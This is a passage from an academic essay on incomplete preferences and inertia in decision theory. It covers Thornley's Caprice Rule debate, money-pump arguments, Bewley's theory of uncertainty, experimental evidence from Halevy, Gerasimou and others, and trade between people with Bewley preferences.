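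Mandler's argument shows why unchanging preferences make a more useful model, but not that people have them. Someone who spends ten years in philosophy may come to like it more. If so, we would expect her to recommend it more warmly to others who have to choose, and to keep that opinion if she is later forced out. If she instead can't rank philosophy against the alternatives and stays out of habit, we have no reason to expect either. As Mandler notes in *Economics without Preferences*, people who stick to the status quo because they can't judge may not think it is better than the alternatives.

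### One observed run or many possible ones?

The three-choice proof uses two starting points. An observer who watches one inert agent make a single series of trades may never find a contradiction. If the agent starts in A, accepts A+ and then refuses B, the ranking A+, A, B explains all its choices. Every finite series has such a ranking if the agent's preferences are transitive. The agent's holdings only improve, and it never prefers a refused option to what it holds then or later. So some complete ranking keeps all its strict preferences and places each refused option below the holding for which the agent refused it. To find a contradiction, the observer needs to see what the agent would do from a second starting point, for example after a reorganization moved it from law to philosophy against its will.

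In online discussions of the Caprice Rule, Thornley and his critics disagreed about whether one utility function can account for the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead. Such an agent chooses an undominated policy and then carries it out without reconsidering. One critic argued that its behaviour can't be distinguished from that of an agent with complete preferences. The critic meant that for any single series of actions, given what the agent believes about its situation, we can find a utility function over outcomes that would have produced those actions.

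Thornley's counterexample was an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. The first two trades suggest that the agent values A and B equally. It prefers B+ to B, so if its preferences were complete, it should have accepted the last trade. The critic answered that the agent may like A best, since a utility maximizer can make unnecessary trades as long as it ends up with its favourite outcome.

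That answer works if the agent foresaw all three offers and the detour was free. If each offer came as a surprise, the agent gave up A for B without expecting to get A back, so the detour doesn't explain the first trade. One run can then rule out every function that rises with salary. Foresight matters because a planner's early trades reveal its view of the whole plan rather than of the career it holds at the time. The supporting-line argument also favours the critic when the agent plans ahead, at least if it has finitely many utility functions. If a planner can randomize over its plans, their scores form a convex set, so any undominated plan it adopts maximizes some weighted average.

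Thornley is right about the agent's choices across possible situations. His agent reliably chooses A+ over A, but it may choose either option when offered A and B, or A+ and B. If we could run it many times from the same start, we would sometimes see it choose A over B and sometimes B over A+, and no ranking that puts A+ above A fits both choices. It can also refuse to give up anything to shift probability between A and B, or between A and B+. An agent with complete preferences would do this only if it were indifferent between A and B and between A and B+, which is impossible if it prefers B+ to B.

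Another objection was that the agent's memory of what it has turned down gradually makes its behaviour complete. Thornley accepted this and said the process would be finished only when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent had turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the pair. That may take a very long time or never happen.

Part of the dispute depends on what "prefer" means. If an agent prefers B to A- whenever it reliably chooses B, then an agent that remembers turning down A has acquired that preference. Thornley also considers a stricter definition, on which the agent must also take opportunities to shift probability from A- to B. An agent that keeps B only because it turned down A need not do so. The looser definition may be enough to predict how one agent will carry out one known plan. A designer needs the stricter one to know how the agent would behave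 with other offers, or whether it would give something up to change the odds.

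## Do people and markets behave this way?

If people behave as Bewley supposed, the gap between their buying and selling prices for a bet should widen as the odds become vaguer. When they can't compare two options, they should also refuse to swap either for the other, even with a small bonus. But loss aversion, which means disliking losses more than liking equal gains, can produce the same behaviour, so a price gap or a refusal is weak evidence of incomplete preferences.

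### The photograph and the insurance contract

Bewley proposed an experiment in which subjects would be offered bets on the age of a stranger in a photograph. The offers would follow a fixed sequence, so that subjects could not influence later offers by their earlier choices, and some outcomes would lose money. The experimenter would pay out only the last bet accepted. The stakes would be large enough to interest the subjects but small enough for utility to be roughly linear in money.

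Bewley doubted that observing inertia would separate his theory from the worst-case rule. The surprise version of inertia requires only that each accepted bet be better than nothing under every prior, and an agent that follows the worst-case rule and has no other stake accepts bets by the same standard. But that agent ranks every pair of bets, so Bewley concluded that only irregular or indeterminate choices would favour his theory. Such choices are hard to interpret because careless subjects also choose irregularly.

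Bewley suggested another experiment, with small insurance contracts on an event that would hurt some subjects and not others, such as the loss of a job. Suppose everyone puts the probability of a layoff between 5% and 15%, utility is linear in money, and a contract pays $1,000 to cover a loss of $1,000. Someone with a secure job will sell the contract only above $150, whether they follow the worst-case rule or have Bewley's preferences. A worker at risk will pay up to $150 under the worst-case rule, but only up to $50 with Bewley's preferences. A gap between buying and selling prices that remains when the buyer is at risk therefore counts against the worst-case rule. Bewley cites 1985 experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tend to confirm such a gap, but he adds that it has many other possible explanations.

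### Gaps, indifference and hedging

Later experiments tested for incomplete preferences without relying on a status quo. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 University of Toronto students bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. In each of twelve rounds, subjects could bet on the left or right shape, or let chance decide between the two bets at odds they picked. For each shape, they also said at what chance of winning they would give up the bet for a lottery with known odds. They could answer with one number or an interval. If the lottery's chance of winning fell inside the interval, a fair draw gave them either the bet or the lottery.

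An interval alone doesn't show that preferences are incomplete, because a person with complete preferences may like to hedge. The experiment uses both bets to limit what hedging can explain. Suppose someone gives the interval 45% to 55% for each shape. They then accept a fair draw between the left bet and a 55% lottery when they could have had the lottery outright, and they do the same with the right bet. If their preferences are complete, each draw must be at least as good to them as the lottery. If they also like hedging, an even mixture of the two draws should be at least as good as the lottery too. But one of the two shapes is larger, so the mixture wins with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.55, or 52.5%, which is worse than 55% for anyone who wants the prize. A preferential gap avoids this contradiction, because accepting a draw then shows only that the person did not prefer the lottery.

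Subjects gave at least one interval in 41% of rounds. In 90% of those rounds, their answers did not fit the common models of complete preferences with several priors, including the worst-case rule. In 43%, they did not fit even a very general class of complete preferences that allows hedging. The intervals averaged about 27 percentage points wide, so even a large improvement in the lottery often did not settle the choice.

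The experiment also separated gaps from indifference. One round showed two squares, and another showed two rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares. Subjects identified the larger shape about equally often in both rounds, but described their uncertainty differently.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
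| Gave at least one interval | 32% | 54% |

Judging a rectangle means combining two lengths, and that seems to have left people unable to rank the bets instead of indifferent between them.

Loss aversion is an unlikely explanation because subjects did not start out owning either bet. Halevy and colleagues also tested a model in which people minimize their greatest possible regret, and it failed for 73% of the intervals. Other forms of regret remain possible explanations. The test also assumes a weak form of transitivity, so a subject with complete preferences that violate it could also fail. There was no status quo, so inertia did not apply. The researchers instead assumed that undecided subjects would randomize, and with that change Bewley's model fitted the intervals well on average.

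In 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tried another way to distinguish incomplete preferences from a taste for hedging. As Halevy and colleagues describe it, subjects could mix a bet on an urn of unknown composition with lotteries at known odds, and then state what they would pay for that option. Cettolin and Riedl took a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incompleteness, because someone who values hedging should pay for it. But a subject might also refuse because they value hedging at less than the smallest possible payment.

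In 2024 Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people leave pairs of gambles unranked and had an algorithm choose for them, using an estimate of their preferences. About 40% of subjects left some pairs unranked, though rarely. They did so about as often when the odds were known as when they were unknown, which suggests that they were unsure of their tastes more than their beliefs and fits Bewley's theory less well. Halevy and colleagues object that subjects had no monetary reason to say truthfully which gambles they couldn't rank, and that someone who strictly preferred to randomize could not teach the algorithm to do so.

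Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, studied choices without risk. At St Andrews, 282 students faced 50 menus of paired gift cards, each pair worth £20, and could select more than one pair from a menu. Half of them could also put off choosing for 30 pence, charged only if that menu later determined their reward. An indifferent person can select both options, so they have no reason to pay for a delay. About half of the students who could delay did so at least once.

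One of three models fitted about 55% of subjects well. Ordinary utility maximization was best for 33% and a model of incomplete preferences for 22%. But a person may also pay to delay in the hope of learning more about their own tastes, or to keep their options open. Selecting every pair on a menu is also ambiguous, since it can mean indifference or a wish to let chance decide. Loss aversion can explain little of the delay, because the students did not own any of the cards, but fear of regretting a choice could still make someone delay.

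### Keeping what one has

In 2017, Santiago Sautua tested why people stick with the status quo. His subjects chose between two real gambles, one of which was the status quo, under conditions designed to separate fear of regretting a switch from indecision due to unknown odds. He found a large amount of inertia and concluded that the two causes were equally important. We therefore cannot attribute every refusal to switch to indecision, and the experiment was not designed to measure loss aversion.

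*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) explains more broadly why people keep what they have. It assumes a policy of trading only when preferences require it, and derives status quo maintenance and the endowment effect, in which people ask more for an object they own than others would pay for it. The paper attributes the endowment effect to how people act when their preferences don't rank the options, whereas psychologists usually attribute it to loss aversion in how people value the object. Mandler (2025) derives the endowment effect and the gap between buying and selling prices from the same policy.

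The paper is mostly theory but includes one experiment. The researchers showed 470 students a picture of a university mug and analysed 464 of the answers. Some students imagined owning the mug and gave a selling price, and others imagined buying it. Two more groups imagined choosing between the mug and a sum of money. One gave the amount above which they would take the money, and the other gave the amount below which they would take the mug.

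| Question | Average amount |
|---|---|
| Sell the mug above | $11.23 |
| Buy the mug below | $7.02 |
| Take the money above | $9.50 |
| Take the mug below | $7.36 |

The last two groups differed by $2.14 even though nobody in them imagined owning the mug, so loss aversion about a possession cannot easily explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to people's reluctance to say they would take the money when the mug's value is unclear. The gap between sellers and buyers was larger, at $4.21, so ownership may have had an additional effect, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The choices were also hypothetical. Each student gave only one cutoff, so the averages do not show that any individual had a gap.

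*Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2016) shows how a price gap could arise without inertia. It derives the gap from people's attempts to complete their preferences and reports an experiment consistent with that account. A price gap could therefore be evidence of incomplete preferences without being evidence that the person follows Bewley's rule.

There is also evidence that the refusals depend on how experimenters run the trades. *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence* reports that the usual reluctance to exchange goods disappeared once the researchers removed features of the procedure that could explain it. They presented this as a problem for loss aversion, but it is also a problem for the inertia explanation. If the subjects kept what they had because they could not rank the goods, a change of procedure should not have made them willing to trade, unless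 it also changed what they took to be the status quo.

The supplement to *Choices without preferences* also uses simulations to test how well inertia serves an agent. In each of a million runs, two agents with the same incomplete preferences received the same 50 random offers. One was inert, and the other chose at random when it had a gap but treated its past choices as precedents. With perfect memory, the second agent ended with something better than the inert agent did in 0.34% of runs, and never with something worse. When the second agent forgot precedents, the inert agent sometimes did better, and the inert agent's advantage grew as forgetting became more frequent. These results concern policies, not people, but they suggest a reason for a forgetful agent to prefer inertia.

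### Trade between people with Bewley preferences

In 2005 Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon showed that when traders in a financial market have Bewley's preferences, a range of prices and allocations can be in equilibrium, whatever the traders own at the start. When there is little uncertainty, the equilibria stay close to those of the standard model. They also gave conditions under which some assets go untraded.

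A small market illustrates the result. Ann will have 4 units of a good if the drug passes its trial and 3 if it fails, and Bob will have 3 and 4. Each values x units at log x. They can trade claims to one unit if the drug passes, at price p, and claims to one unit if it fails, at price 1 − p. If both knew that the probability of a pass was 0.45, they would insure each other fully at p = 0.45. Ann would then have 3.45 units whether the drug passed or failed, and Bob would have 3.55.

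Now suppose that each has priors from 0.3 to 0.6. An extra unit is worth π/4 to Ann if the drug passes and (1 − π)/3 if it fails. She sells a small claim on a pass only if the price is higher than its relative value to her under every prior. That value peaks at 0.15/(0.15 + 0.133), or about 0.53, when π = 0.6. Bob buys only if the price is below his lowest relative value, about 0.36. At any price in between, neither wants to trade, so all those prices are equilibria.

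| Ann's units (pass, fail) | Bob's units (pass, fail) | Range of priors | Ann sells above | Bob buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5, 2 | 2, 5 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.375 | 0.52 |

Trade resumes if their doubt narrows or if they have more risk to share. Even in the last row they cannot insure fully. For a sure amount to be better than what they have now under every prior, Ann would need more than 3.47 units and Bob more than 3.80. Together that is more than 7.27 units, and there are only 7.

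Without inertia, more outcomes are possible in the first row. Ann and Bob might both choose as if the probability were 0.3 and insure fully at a price of 0.3, or do the same at 0.6. Their preferences allow either trade, although neither is an improvement for both of them under every prior. Inertia excludes these trades but still leaves a range of possible prices.

Bewley hoped the theory would also explain rigid wages. If a firm's prospects are vague, its owners and workers may disagree about a fair wage even when they share all their information. Each side then has room to exaggerate, and strikes may be needed to discourage exaggeration. Simple, long-term contracts reduce such bargaining. He presented this as an intuitive sketch, not a proof.

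Real markets lack many kinds of insurance, but that is weak evidence for the theory. A seller may fear that the buyer knows more about the risk, or the contract may cost more to write than it is worth. To tell these causes apart from incomplete preferences, we would need to know the traders' ranges of probability as well as the prices at which they refuse to trade.

### From behaviour to rationality

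The experiments make it harder to dismiss every apparent gap in preferences as carelessness. Halevy and colleagues' subjects took a median of 42.5 seconds over answers that did not fit the common models with several priors, compared with 31 seconds over the others. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people who could defer at a small cost generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. Gerasimou also found that 13% of those who could defer were perfectly consistent in their active choices, compared with 4% of those who could not. Some of the inconsistency that economists observe may therefore come from forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank.

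But a common habit can still be a mistake. Someone who keeps a mug because they can't put a price on it may be following a sensible policy, or they may be avoiding a comparison they could easily make. Experiments can distinguish these cases only if they also test whether more time or information would help the person set a price. Even if it wouldn't, observing more people with incomplete rankings can't settle whether rationality requires a complete one. The inert agent's immunity to money pumps also doesn't depend on how many people follow the inertia rule.
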